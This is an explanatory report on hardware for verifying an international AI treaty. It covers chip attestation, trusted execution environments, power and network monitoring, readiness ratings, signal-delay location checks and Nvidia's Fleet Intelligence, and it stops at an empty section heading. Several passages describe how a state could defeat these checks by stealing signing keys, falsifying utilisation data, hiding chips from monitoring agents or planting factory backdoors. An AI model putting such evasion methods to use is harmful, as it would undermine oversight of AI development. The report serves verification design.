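# How ready is the hardware for verifying an AI treaty: maturity, cost and development time

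## What a treaty would ask of the hardware

In arms control, verification means the declarations, inspections and instruments that let one state check whether another is keeping an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, uses them to make sure that nobody diverts nuclear technology to military purposes. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) treats the agency's methods as a possible guide for AI.

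Hardly anything of the sort exists for AI. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor that, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Washington and Beijing have also discussed an emergency channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that it was not yet operating in mid-November. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more, since each would have more reason to believe that the other complies.

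Researchers have proposed much more demanding promises than these, such as a limit on the computation anyone may use to train one AI system. Many of the methods they propose for checking such a limit rely on hardware in or near AI chips, the specialised processors (also called accelerators) that train and run AI. Experts disagree widely on whether this hardware could work between rival states. According to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief that drew on an expert roundtable, optimists think it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

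### Why the chips

An AI system is built from data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms are files that anyone with access can copy and carry away on a drive, while compute comes from physical hardware that takes up space and gives off heat. The UN Scientific Advisory Board bases its case for checking chips largely on this difference. Frontier AI needs enormous amounts of compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are easier to spot than files, suppliers can withhold chips, and inspectors can count them.

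Very few companies can make frontier AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The paper also cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of those to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller firms and unidentified owners.

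A fixed ceiling on compute restricts AI capabilities less each year, because better algorithms need less compute for the same result. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds that the most powerful consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as AI chips, so a treaty that ignores them leaves a gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concedes that no fixed limit on compute is likely to hold a capability down indefinitely, but argues that checks on chips can keep the newest systems under observation while everyone else prepares defences.

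### What a state would have to prove

A treaty could require proof that chips are where their owner declares them to be. It could also require proof that no training run exceeds a limit, which treaty drafts express in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up training. The drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training outright above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Or a treaty could allow only approved models to run at scale, such as models that have passed a test for how much they help someone build weapons of mass destruction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which discusses a proposed secure processor beside each accelerator, adds claims about the type of training data and the claim that no significant unverified work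 took place in a given data centre, though this last claim would hold only for data centres with the device.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, borrow two roles from computer security: a prover, whose computing is under examination, and a verifier, who examines it. In a treaty between two great powers, each state would be both. The prover first declares which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it has used them for, including the model, the training data and the code. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The verifier then has to find out whether the declaration is true and complete.

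An invented case makes this easier to follow. Suppose a treaty caps any training run at 10²⁵ FLOP. A state declares one run, on 8,000 of the 10,000 accelerators in a certain data centre, for 30 days. If each accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is plausible for an Nvidia H100, the run comes to about 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is legal. Baker and colleagues' four subgoals are the four ways in which that declaration could mislead:

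- 1.A, outputs were produced as declared. The model that the state presents really came out of the run it describes.
- 1.B, declared work follows the rules. An honest declaration can still describe a violation, such as training data that contains prohibited biological sequences.
- 2.A, all use of known data centres is accounted for. The state has said nothing about the other 2,000 accelerators. Had they quietly joined the run, the total would be 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over the cap.
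- 2.B, no hidden data centres exist. The whole declaration may be accurate while a bigger run goes on elsewhere.

A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks and will presumably choose the weakest, so a verification regime is about as strong as that check.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each a family of methods that could in principle cover all four subgoals alone. Three are technical: security features inside the chip, network taps on the cables between machines, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people and need little preparation. They are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and a group that large would be hard to keep quiet, though a state could confine a violation to a small vetted group, and automation may reduce the number of people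 who could leak. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems.

Hardware suits 1.A, 1.B and 2.A, where the verifier already knows which building to inspect. It helps much less with 2.B, because a device in a declared data centre seems unlikely ever to show what happens in an undeclared one. Chips that need a licence to run would make a secret data centre useless, but somebody would first have to track down the older chips that have no such lock. Otherwise, verifiers have to search for secret sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that searching fails quickly as sites shrink. In the test they cite, a classifier of satellite images caught every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one in its sample. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping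 container. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open study, as they admit, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

### One training run, checked in three places

A verification mechanism can sit inside the accelerator, on equipment attached to existing machines, or in a separate auditing environment (a sealed cluster where the two sides examine secret records together). The table groups the main proposals from Baker and colleagues by location. It does not show their maturity, which engineers grade on a nine-step readiness scale.

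| Subgoal | Inside the chip | Attached to existing machines | Auditing environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A Outputs produced as declared | Signed record of the code and data behind each model | Log of traffic between machines | Rerun of sampled pieces of the work |
| 1.B Declared work follows the rules | Tests inside the chip's protected area | None | Tests on the model, data and code |
| 2.A Known data centres accounted for | Signed records that the owner cannot omit | Traffic logs, power readings | Analysis of the logs and readings |
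| 2.B No hidden data centres | Chips that refuse non-compliant work | Sealed servers that do the same; cameras and IDs to follow chips from the factory | None |

Some of the hardware for checking a declared run is inside the chip itself. When an accelerator starts up, secure boot lets it load only approved system software. The chip also holds a private key, a secret number that its owner should be unable to read. It can use this key to sign an attestation, a statement of which chip it is and what software it is running, and the verifier can check the signature remotely. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, also have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area meant to keep code and data safe even from the hardware's owner. Companies sell this as confidential computing, mostly to cloud customers who don't want the cloud provider reading their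 data.

In the example, the 8,000 accelerators would sign a certificate that this model came from this code and this data. If the signatures are sound, that answers 1.A. But a certificate covers only the job it describes, and the state might hand over one certificate and delete another. Baker and colleagues describe system software that would make such omissions impossible, but only in outline. The scheme also depends on keeping the signing key secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that anyone who extracts the key can make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks today's confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but that it might be foolhardy to rely on it against the United States or China.

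A verifier who distrusts the chip can monitor it from outside with a network tap, which copies or fingerprints the traffic on a data-centre cable. Since that traffic contains the state's secrets, the verifier would keep only a hash of it, which is a short string computed from the data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and in practice nobody can work back from the hash to the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that hashes and timestamps everything going into and out of the data centre. The state keeps the original data and, if the verifier asks later, must show that its declared work matches the hashes. Because the hashes were recorded at the time, the state cannot replace the original data with an invented record.

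Power meters would help the verifier check whether the 2,000 supposedly idle accelerators are really idle. Busy chips draw more current than idle ones, so the verifier can estimate from the readings how much computing took place and subtract what the state declared. The estimate will be rough, but in the example breaking the cap takes about 21 per cent more compute than the state declared, which a method with a 5 per cent error would detect. A state that declared 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, however, could break the cap within that margin of error. A treaty that lets states work closer to the cap therefore needs more precise sensors.

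Hashes and power readings can't show whether the training data was legal. Checking that requires opening the records, which is the purpose of the auditing environment. Harack and colleagues describe it as a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together. The state brings in its code, its training data and the copies of the model it saved during training. The cluster hashes these files and compares the results with the earlier commitments to detect any altered file. The verifier then picks stretches of the run at random, repeats each one from the saved copy at its start, and checks whether the result approximately matches the next saved copy. After that it can search the data for prohibited material and test the model for dangerous abilities. Only an agreed verdict leaves the data centre, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

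Each side guards against the other. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and secures the machines, while the prover controls what information leaves them. The verifier also has secrets to protect, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons contains some of that knowledge, and a state that has seen the questions could train its model to pass them. A prover might construct a false training history that survives recomputation, and ruling this out takes further tests.

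The neutral data centre works the same way whether its commitments come from the chip or from the network. Harack and colleagues suggest building both versions, so that if one is broken the other still works. They judge that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. That estimate depends on hardware that nobody had deployed for verification when they wrote.

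### Inspectors in place of devices

A treaty need not wait for all of this. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the approaches they survey need years of research first, but they also stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, engineers could build accelerators that prove their location by how fast they respond to signals from servers around the world, but inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

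The same substitution works for some limits on use. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre has split its accelerators into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and only slow links between groups and to the outside. Such groups can answer users' questions in text but can't efficiently join in one large training run, and inspectors can check the cables without looking at any code. If doubt remains, Koopmanschap and Barten propose powering off the hardware in question and having inspectors verify that it stays off. If that still leaves uncertainty, their last resort is to shut down the whole facility.

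*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) divides methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need rules about advanced hardware. Inspections need permission, and a state may refuse it for the buildings that matter if its military or intelligence services compute there. Nuclear inspectors have long worked with an escort from the host country, who limits where they go. But as Harack points out, people remember what they see, whereas both sides can examine a piece of code down to the byte to make sure that it keeps no information.

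Visual inspection also has limits. Inspectors can count accelerators and confirm that a cable is unplugged, but they would need the state's code and data to learn what those accelerators computed last month. No government is likely to share that code and data with foreign inspectors.

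## How to rate the readiness of a mechanism

Engineers usually describe how far a technology has come by its technology readiness level (TRL). NASA, the US space agency, developed the scale to judge whether new equipment was ready to fly, and many funders and procurement offices now use it. It has nine levels:

- TRL 1: researchers have observed the basic principle.
- TRL 2: someone has worked out how to apply it.
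- TRL 3: experiments show that the central idea can work.
- TRL 4: the main parts work together in a laboratory.
- TRL 5: they also work in realistic surroundings.
- TRL 6: a prototype of the system works in realistic surroundings.
- TRL 7: a prototype works in the place where people will use it.
- TRL 8: the finished system has passed its qualification tests.
- TRL 9: the system has proved itself in normal use.

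A new camera for a spacecraft might reach TRL 4 on a laboratory bench, TRL 6 in a vacuum chamber and TRL 9 after a successful mission.

### Twenty mechanisms in four tiers

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adapted this scale to AI governance. Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, collected hardware-related proposals from the literature of 2022 to 2026 and merged the overlapping ones into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Each rating reflects the most advanced version that anyone has publicly documented, and where sources disagreed Ansari took the more cautious view. The ratings fall into four tiers:

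- Currently deployable (TRL 7–9). A working prototype or product exists. Examples are data-centre inspections, export controls, cloud billing records and coarse power monitoring.
- Near-term (TRL 4–6). Engineers still have work to do, but they need no fundamental research. A registry of AI chips belongs here.
- Requires R&D (TRL 2–3). The idea is plausible but has no working prototype. This tier holds counters inside the chip that add up its FLOP, cryptographic proofs of training, and off-switches built into the hardware.
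- Speculative (TRL 1). Nobody has a clear path to building it. One example is a cryptographic lock that lets a large training run start only after several governments have signed.

Some mechanisms appear in two tiers because an easy version and a hard version exist.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Six mechanisms form the core of verification under a multilateral treaty: FLOP counters, proofs of training, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches, inspections and controls on the chip supply chain. (FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, joins a secure processor to an enclosure that reacts to tampering.) Four of the six require R&D. Domestic regulation can rely on much more mature mechanisms, because a government can question its own cloud companies about their customers and billing records.

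The two exceptions are inspections, which Ansari rates as deployable, and supply-chain controls, some of which are already in force. A treaty could therefore start with these two. But both mostly help a verifier find and count chips, and the four missing mechanisms are the ones that would show or limit what those chips compute.

These ratings are one person's reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and Ansari notes that classified or proprietary projects may be further along. The ratings also include political judgments. Ansari rates remote disabling of chips as "requires R&D" on technical grounds and "speculative" on political ones, because many states would refuse chips that a foreign power can switch off. That objection may well be decisive, but engineering can't remove it, so it doesn't belong on a TRL scale.

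### Where the assessors disagree

Three assessments from 2024 measure readiness differently. Scher and Thiergart give each mechanism a feasibility grade and an estimate of the time needed to design and implement it. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably deliver in a year. "Low" covers mechanisms that are either technologically very difficult or politically hopeless. They have little confidence in most of these estimates.

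*Verification methods for international AI agreements* ranks ten methods by how much research each still needs, from least to most. Whistleblowers and customs data come first because governments already use them, and the two methods that depend on new chip features come last.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that set out the FlexHEG idea, rates individual components with a colour key that runs from TRL 2 to TRL 6. It aimed to bring all of them to TRL 7 or higher and described convincing prototypes as possible by the end of 2025. But in April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had fabricated the design or tested it against physical attack. Rating components separately can also make the whole system look more ready than it is, because a processor at TRL 6 inside an enclosure at TRL 3 would still be a system that nobody has shown to work.

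The table compares the three assessments that cover whole mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Ansari | Scher and Thiergart | *Verification methods for international AI agreements* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspections | Currently deployable | High, under 1 year (counting chips) | Expertise exists, standards do not |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for coarse detection, near-term for identifying AI work | Medium, under 1 year (telling training from use) | Exists, but little work links it to training |
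| Location tracking by response time | Near-term in software, R&D for tamper-resistant hardware | High, 2–4 years | Hardware needs more research |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative inside the chip | High, 1–2 years outside; Medium, 3–5 years inside | Not rated |
| TEE attestation of workloads | Requires R&D | Medium, 1–4 years (TEE) | Not rated |
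| Recomputation and proof of training | Requires R&D | Medium, 1–5 years | Not rated |
| Chips that monitor their own use | Requires R&D | Medium, 2–5 years (FlexHEG) | Hardware, firmware and drivers need more research |

All three rate inspections as more ready than any mechanism inside the chip. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on many of the same papers. Ansari also cites *Verification methods for international AI agreements* to support the rating for inspections.

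Some disagreements come from rating different things under one name. Location tracking works because no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of it. The software for this is simple, and Ansari's "near-term" refers to that software. Scher and Thiergart also consider key theft. They don't know whether current chips are secure enough against it, which helps explain how a mechanism with "High" feasibility could still take two to four years.

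Ratings differ most for chips with built-in limits on how fast they exchange data with chips outside their own group. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build these in three to five years, while Ansari calls them speculative. Ansari's reasons are partly about usefulness. Nobody has worked out which limit would stop frontier training but allow ordinary scientific computing, and new training methods need less and less communication between chips. These are good reasons to doubt the mechanism, but they don't show that the chips would be hard to build.

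The time estimates also rest on different political assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume a worldwide commitment comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ansari does not, and allows six to eight years or more to develop and deploy the most demanding mechanisms.

### What a readiness level leaves out

The bigger problem is that the TRL scale measures whether a technology works in its intended environment, but not whether it withstands an opponent who adapts. A spacecraft has to survive vacuum and radiation, which stay the same when engineers improve its shielding. A state that wants to hide a training run will respond to improvements in the verification mechanism, and it has the machine in its own building.

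Workload classification shows how misleading a high rating can be. Software trained on records from an MIT supercomputer, whose users had no reason to hide what they were doing, identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, using readings such as power consumption and network traffic. Ansari therefore rates the method as currently deployable in cooperative clouds, but adds that nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart think a state could defeat some of these measurements by making its training about 20 per cent more expensive, which it could easily afford.

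In practice, assessors tend to rate a technology by the environment where it already works. This is arguably a misuse of the scale, because TRL 7 requires a demonstration in the real operating environment, which for a treaty is a data centre run by a suspect state. A strict assessor would therefore give almost every technical mechanism a low rating.

Ansari partly corrects for this by separating three kinds of opponent. Commercial cheats mostly attack software, and secure boot with signed firmware can in principle stop them. Well-funded private groups can also read secrets from tiny changes in a chip's power use, or disturb its voltage at the moment it checks a licence. State laboratories can open the package, probe the wiring and edit individual circuits with an ion beam. Making a chip that survives all these attacks may be impossible.

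### Opponents who fear being caught

A treaty may not need such a chip. Ansari points out that editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is implausibly expensive even for a state, and proposes requiring only that an attack leave evidence. Nuclear inspectors already work this way. The IAEA puts seals with unique identifiers on nuclear material. Anyone can break a seal, but inspectors examine the seals on each visit and will see if someone has.

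This approach suits what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught, so a good chance of detection is enough to deter it. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the model in 2007 as a middle ground between a "semi-honest" party, which follows the rules but tries to learn secrets from what it sees, and a "malicious" party, which will do anything. The flexHEG memo effectively assumes a malicious party, since it requires that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the device.

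Inspectors can have a high chance of detecting tampering from a small random sample of chips if many chips have been altered. Suppose a state has 10,000 accelerators and must tamper with 2,000 of them to hide an illegal run. If inspectors take apart 20 at random and tampering always leaves a visible trace, the chance that they miss every altered chip is about 0.8²⁰, or 1 per cent. If the state needs to alter only 100 chips, inspectors who open 20 have just an 18 per cent chance of finding an altered one, and they would have to open about 300 to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

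The probability of detection a treaty needs depends on the stakes. If a state gains *G* by cheating successfully and loses *L* if caught, cheating stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). This threshold is 50 per cent if the state values the gain and the loss equally, and 90 per cent if it values the gain at nine times the loss. Scher and Thiergart expect that the gains from advanced AI may look very large and that states might spend billions of dollars on evading verification, so a treaty on frontier AI could need a detection probability near 90 per cent.

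The model also assumes that inspectors can freely choose which chips to open, that they arrive before the illegal run has given the state a decisive lead, and that tampering leaves a trace they can recognise. A backdoor inserted at the factory could defeat the inspections because every chip in the production run would look the same. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on single chips. The model also doesn't cover a government that leaves the treaty and trains in the open.

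### Three questions to ask instead

A rating becomes more useful if it answers three questions. In which environment has the mechanism worked? Against whom? And at what scale?

To apply the three questions, a rater compares the exact claim that the treaty clause needs with the most demanding test that the mechanism has passed. All three answers should come from the same test. If one chip resisted lasers on a laboratory bench and a similar chip sold a million units, the two results together do not show that a million chips resist lasers. Where the answers fall short of the clause, engineers can see what to test next.

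For attestation on its H100, for example, Nvidia fuses signing keys into each chip during manufacture, and a protected area of the server's main processor verifies the signed reports.

As a commercial product, attestation is at TRL 9 on the usual scale. It runs in ordinary data centres, where the likely attackers are other customers or the cloud provider's staff, working mostly through software. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, it worked on only one GPU at a time, but that was enough for many customers.

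Now suppose a state offers the same signatures as proof that 8,000 accelerators spent 30 days on a legal training run. The environment would be the state's own building, with its engineers inside and the verifier abroad. None of the four assessments describes a trial under such conditions. The opponent would have state laboratories, and the chip's protections, according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Researchers have also repeatedly broken the TEEs in ordinary processors. China would also have to trust keys that an American company installed. Support for a whole server or even a rack would still fall far short of the required scale of 8,000 accelerators.

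For this use, Ansari's "requires R&D" seems about right, although "no working prototype" doesn't fit well because Nvidia already sells the product. The covert-adversary model improves the outlook only for some attacks. Random inspections will probably expose a state that has to extract thousands of keys one by one and damages a chip each time, but they won't expose one that exploits a single firmware flaw that works on every chip and leaves no trace. A useful test would give a red team (a group paid to break the system) a rack of accelerators and several months to forge reports. Inspectors would then try to find the attacked chips without being told which they were.

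## What commercial accelerators can already do

The signed reports that a red team would try to forge come from security features Nvidia built for ordinary customers. A company that rents accelerators wants to know that they are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. A treaty would require something closer to a record of everything the chip has done, which such a company doesn't need.

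### What each feature proves

Nvidia's three most recent generations of data-centre accelerator are Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia sells Rubin with its own Vera processor under the name Vera Rubin. The three generations share most of their security features, but the newer ones encrypt more of the links between chips.

| Feature | Nvidia generations | What it shows | What it leaves open |
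|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | All three | The chip loaded firmware that Nvidia had signed | Flaws in that firmware, and every program that runs later |
| Device key | All three | A message came from this particular chip | Who uses the chip, and whether anyone has copied the key |
| Attestation | All three, but Fleet Intelligence (Nvidia's monitoring service) supports it only on Blackwell and Rubin | Firmware and settings matched Nvidia's reference values at the time of the check | What the chip computed |
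| Confidential-computing mode | All three | A job ran in a protected area that the machine's owner could not read | Jobs that ran outside this mode |
| Encrypted links | Hopper: to the main processor. Blackwell: also between GPUs. Rubin: across a rack of 72 GPUs | Nobody on the cable could read the traffic or change it unnoticed | What the traffic was for |
| Performance counters | All three | How hard the chip was working | Whether the owner has reset or altered the readings |

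Nvidia (2026) explains how attestation works in a post introducing Fleet Intelligence. Software on the server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, and the chip signs them with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia. An Nvidia server compares the measurements with a list of expected values, which Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The verifier therefore has to trust Nvidia for both the keys and the list.

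Confidential-computing mode extends the protection to a customer's job. Intel, which makes processors that can be used for this, says a protected virtual machine on the main processor exchanges keys with the GPU, and the two then communicate over an encrypted channel. Intel's attestation service can check the processor and GPU together, examining the processor's evidence itself and sending the GPU's evidence to Nvidia.

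Under a treaty, the verifier needs assurance that the machine's owner can't alter the job or the record of it. Hiding the job from the owner achieves little, because the prover may be both the owner and the customer. Secrecy can even hinder verification. On the H100, the full confidential mode switches off the performance counters because their readings could leak details of the job. A separate developer mode leaves them on, but Nvidia intends it for testing software.

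### Why an attested chip can still hide work

For a treaty, the most serious gap is that attestations do not account for a chip's total use. Suppose a state presents flawless attestations for 500 hours of legal work on each of 8,000 accelerators in a 30-day month, which has 720 hours. The attestations would look the same whether the chips were switched off for the other 220 hours or used for an illegal run. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, those hours would add about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the illegal run.

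To close this gap, an accelerator would need a counter that only goes up and that its owner can't reset. The chip would sign the counter's reading at the start and end of the month, and the verifier would subtract the declared work from the difference to find any undeclared work.

Commercial accelerators already have some of the circuitry for a meter. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, Nvidia's H100 counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on its links, and tracks its power consumption. Adapting these counters would be the cheapest way to build a meter. But Nvidia made them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest of the proposed meters against a determined cheat, and would use them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate.

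A treaty would also have to cover accelerators from other companies. AMD has built its confidential computing mainly around its server processors, which, like Intel's, can provide the protected virtual machine for an Nvidia GPU. Google uses attestation on its own accelerators, TPUs, for Private AI Compute, a service that processes users' personal data in a sealed part of its cloud. But Google runs many of its TPUs itself, so the company vouching for the chips would often be the one under inspection. Washington would have the same problem with Huawei's Ascend accelerators that Beijing has with Nvidia's, because a company from the rival state would control the keys.

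### Locating a chip by signal delay

None of these features alone gives a chip's location. GPS is little help because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

Internet addresses are also unreliable evidence of where chips are. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs behind addresses that appeared to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Operators had left a monitoring tool open to the internet. The GPUs included 32 B300s, an advanced Blackwell model under strict US export controls. But Lava warned that the hardware could be elsewhere, because a proxy server can route traffic through China.

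Signal delay is much harder to fake, because nothing travels faster than light. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The server multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of the signal. The chip cannot be farther away than the result.

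Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. In general, the distance is at most *vt*/2, where *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the round-trip time.

A cautious verifier would assume a larger radius of up to 1,500 km, because a cheat could use radio links. These carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond.

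The true distance is usually much shorter than either figure, because cables rarely run in a straight line, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the fibre estimate. The verifier can repeat the measurement and keep the fastest reply, which removes the effect of temporary congestion. Using several landmark servers also helps, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the measurement can prove that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away.

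This precision is often enough for export controls. Suppose a company has exported accelerators to Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from the landmark server in Singapore. Hainan, in southern China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply within 10 ms rules out Hainan and everything north of it, even if the signal travelled by radio.

Verifying a treaty may require knowing which building a chip is in, and the method is much too coarse for that. A circle with a 1,000 km radius around Shanghai includes both Wuhan and Seoul. Putting the landmark server inside the declared data centre would shrink the circle, but the time the chip takes to sign would then account for most of the radius. If signing takes one millisecond, the radius is still at least 100 km, and a state could move the chip to a secret site in the next city.

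An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which machines check that their usual neighbours are still there. This shows that the machines have stayed together but not where they are, and anyone who wanted to move one unnoticed would have to move the whole group.

### Why the key matters so much

The calculation assumes that only the accelerator could have signed the reply. Suppose a smuggler leaves an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to pass the server's messages on to an accelerator in China. The extra journey makes the reply late, and the check fails. But if the smuggler has copied the accelerator's key, the computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the reply itself, wherever the accelerator is, and more accurate timing wouldn't expose this.

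Because keys could be stolen in this way, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised GPUs it had seen before with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. Verifying a treaty would be much harder, because the method would have to tell apart thousands of chips of the same model while their owner tries to make one pass for another.

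The method also depends on the chip being connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that signal checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It suggests starting with signal checks, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong. A video is cheaper than a visit, but the operator could stage it or generate it with AI.

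### What signal checks cost

Signal checks are cheap because the chips already have the necessary hardware. Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. An earlier paper, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

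Another IAPS estimate, which Transformer reports, is much higher. It assumes 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Existing servers might be enough, since a demonstration on H100s used Google's cloud. But even the highest figure comes to only $125 a year per chip if the system covers 100,000 accelerators.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared signal checks, which it calls ping-based location verification, with the alternatives. It judged signal checks and physical inspections to be the two best methods. CSET found signal checks more cost-effective in its cost-benefit analysis, and concluded that the most effective system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections.

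Sworn statements by companies are a third option under the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks. Infobae, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, said that CSET had concluded in September 2026 that signal checks were also the cheapest option. This probably means cheapest for a given degree of assurance, which fits CSET's own term, "cost-effective". A company can write a sworn statement for almost nothing, but the statement gives the verifier no independent evidence.

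### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing Nvidia has released to a verification system. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. Its main purpose is to help operators find faulty, overheated or idle accelerators.

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads data such as power use, temperature, utilisation and errors, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can view the whole fleet on a dashboard. It also runs the attestation check once a day or whenever the customer asks. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, and says the agent can't change settings on the server. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the agent also can't disable a chip that turns up in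 the wrong country.

Hopper chips can use the service but not its attestation, so an H100 may appear on the dashboard without signed proof that it is genuine. According to Nvidia's installation guide, the attestation also does not cover systems in confidential-computing mode. An operator who wants attestation in that mode would need a separate process.

It is less clear how the service establishes location. In December 2025 TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a feature that estimated a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's technical post of May 2026 describes no such measurement and says only that the dashboard can group servers enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had still not explained exactly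 how it would verify locations during government audits. If the location is simply what the customer entered, someone still has to check it.

The bigger weakness for a treaty is that the customer installs and runs the agent. A state with 10,000 accelerators could install it only on servers holding 8,000 of them, and the dashboard would show a healthy fleet of 8,000. Nvidia describes signatures on the integrity measurements but not on the utilisation figures, so whoever controls the server could probably falsify the utilisation figures.

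Gaps in the data would also be hard to interpret. Lava found a serious flaw in DCGM Exporter, another Nvidia monitoring tool, that let anyone who could reach it crash the monitoring. Nvidia has since fixed it, but with flaws like this, a verifier who lost contact with a data centre for a day couldn't easily tell whether the monitoring had really failed or the operator had deliberately stopped it and blamed a fault.

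Using the tool was originally voluntary everywhere, so Jacobs concluded that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it. But Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who runs the tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

On 30 November Nvidia said the tool reached more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is far more than in any laboratory trial, but only about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Most of the operators presumably chose to take part, so the deployment is weak evidence of how the tool would perform on an operator with something to hide.

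## The security record of trusted execution environments

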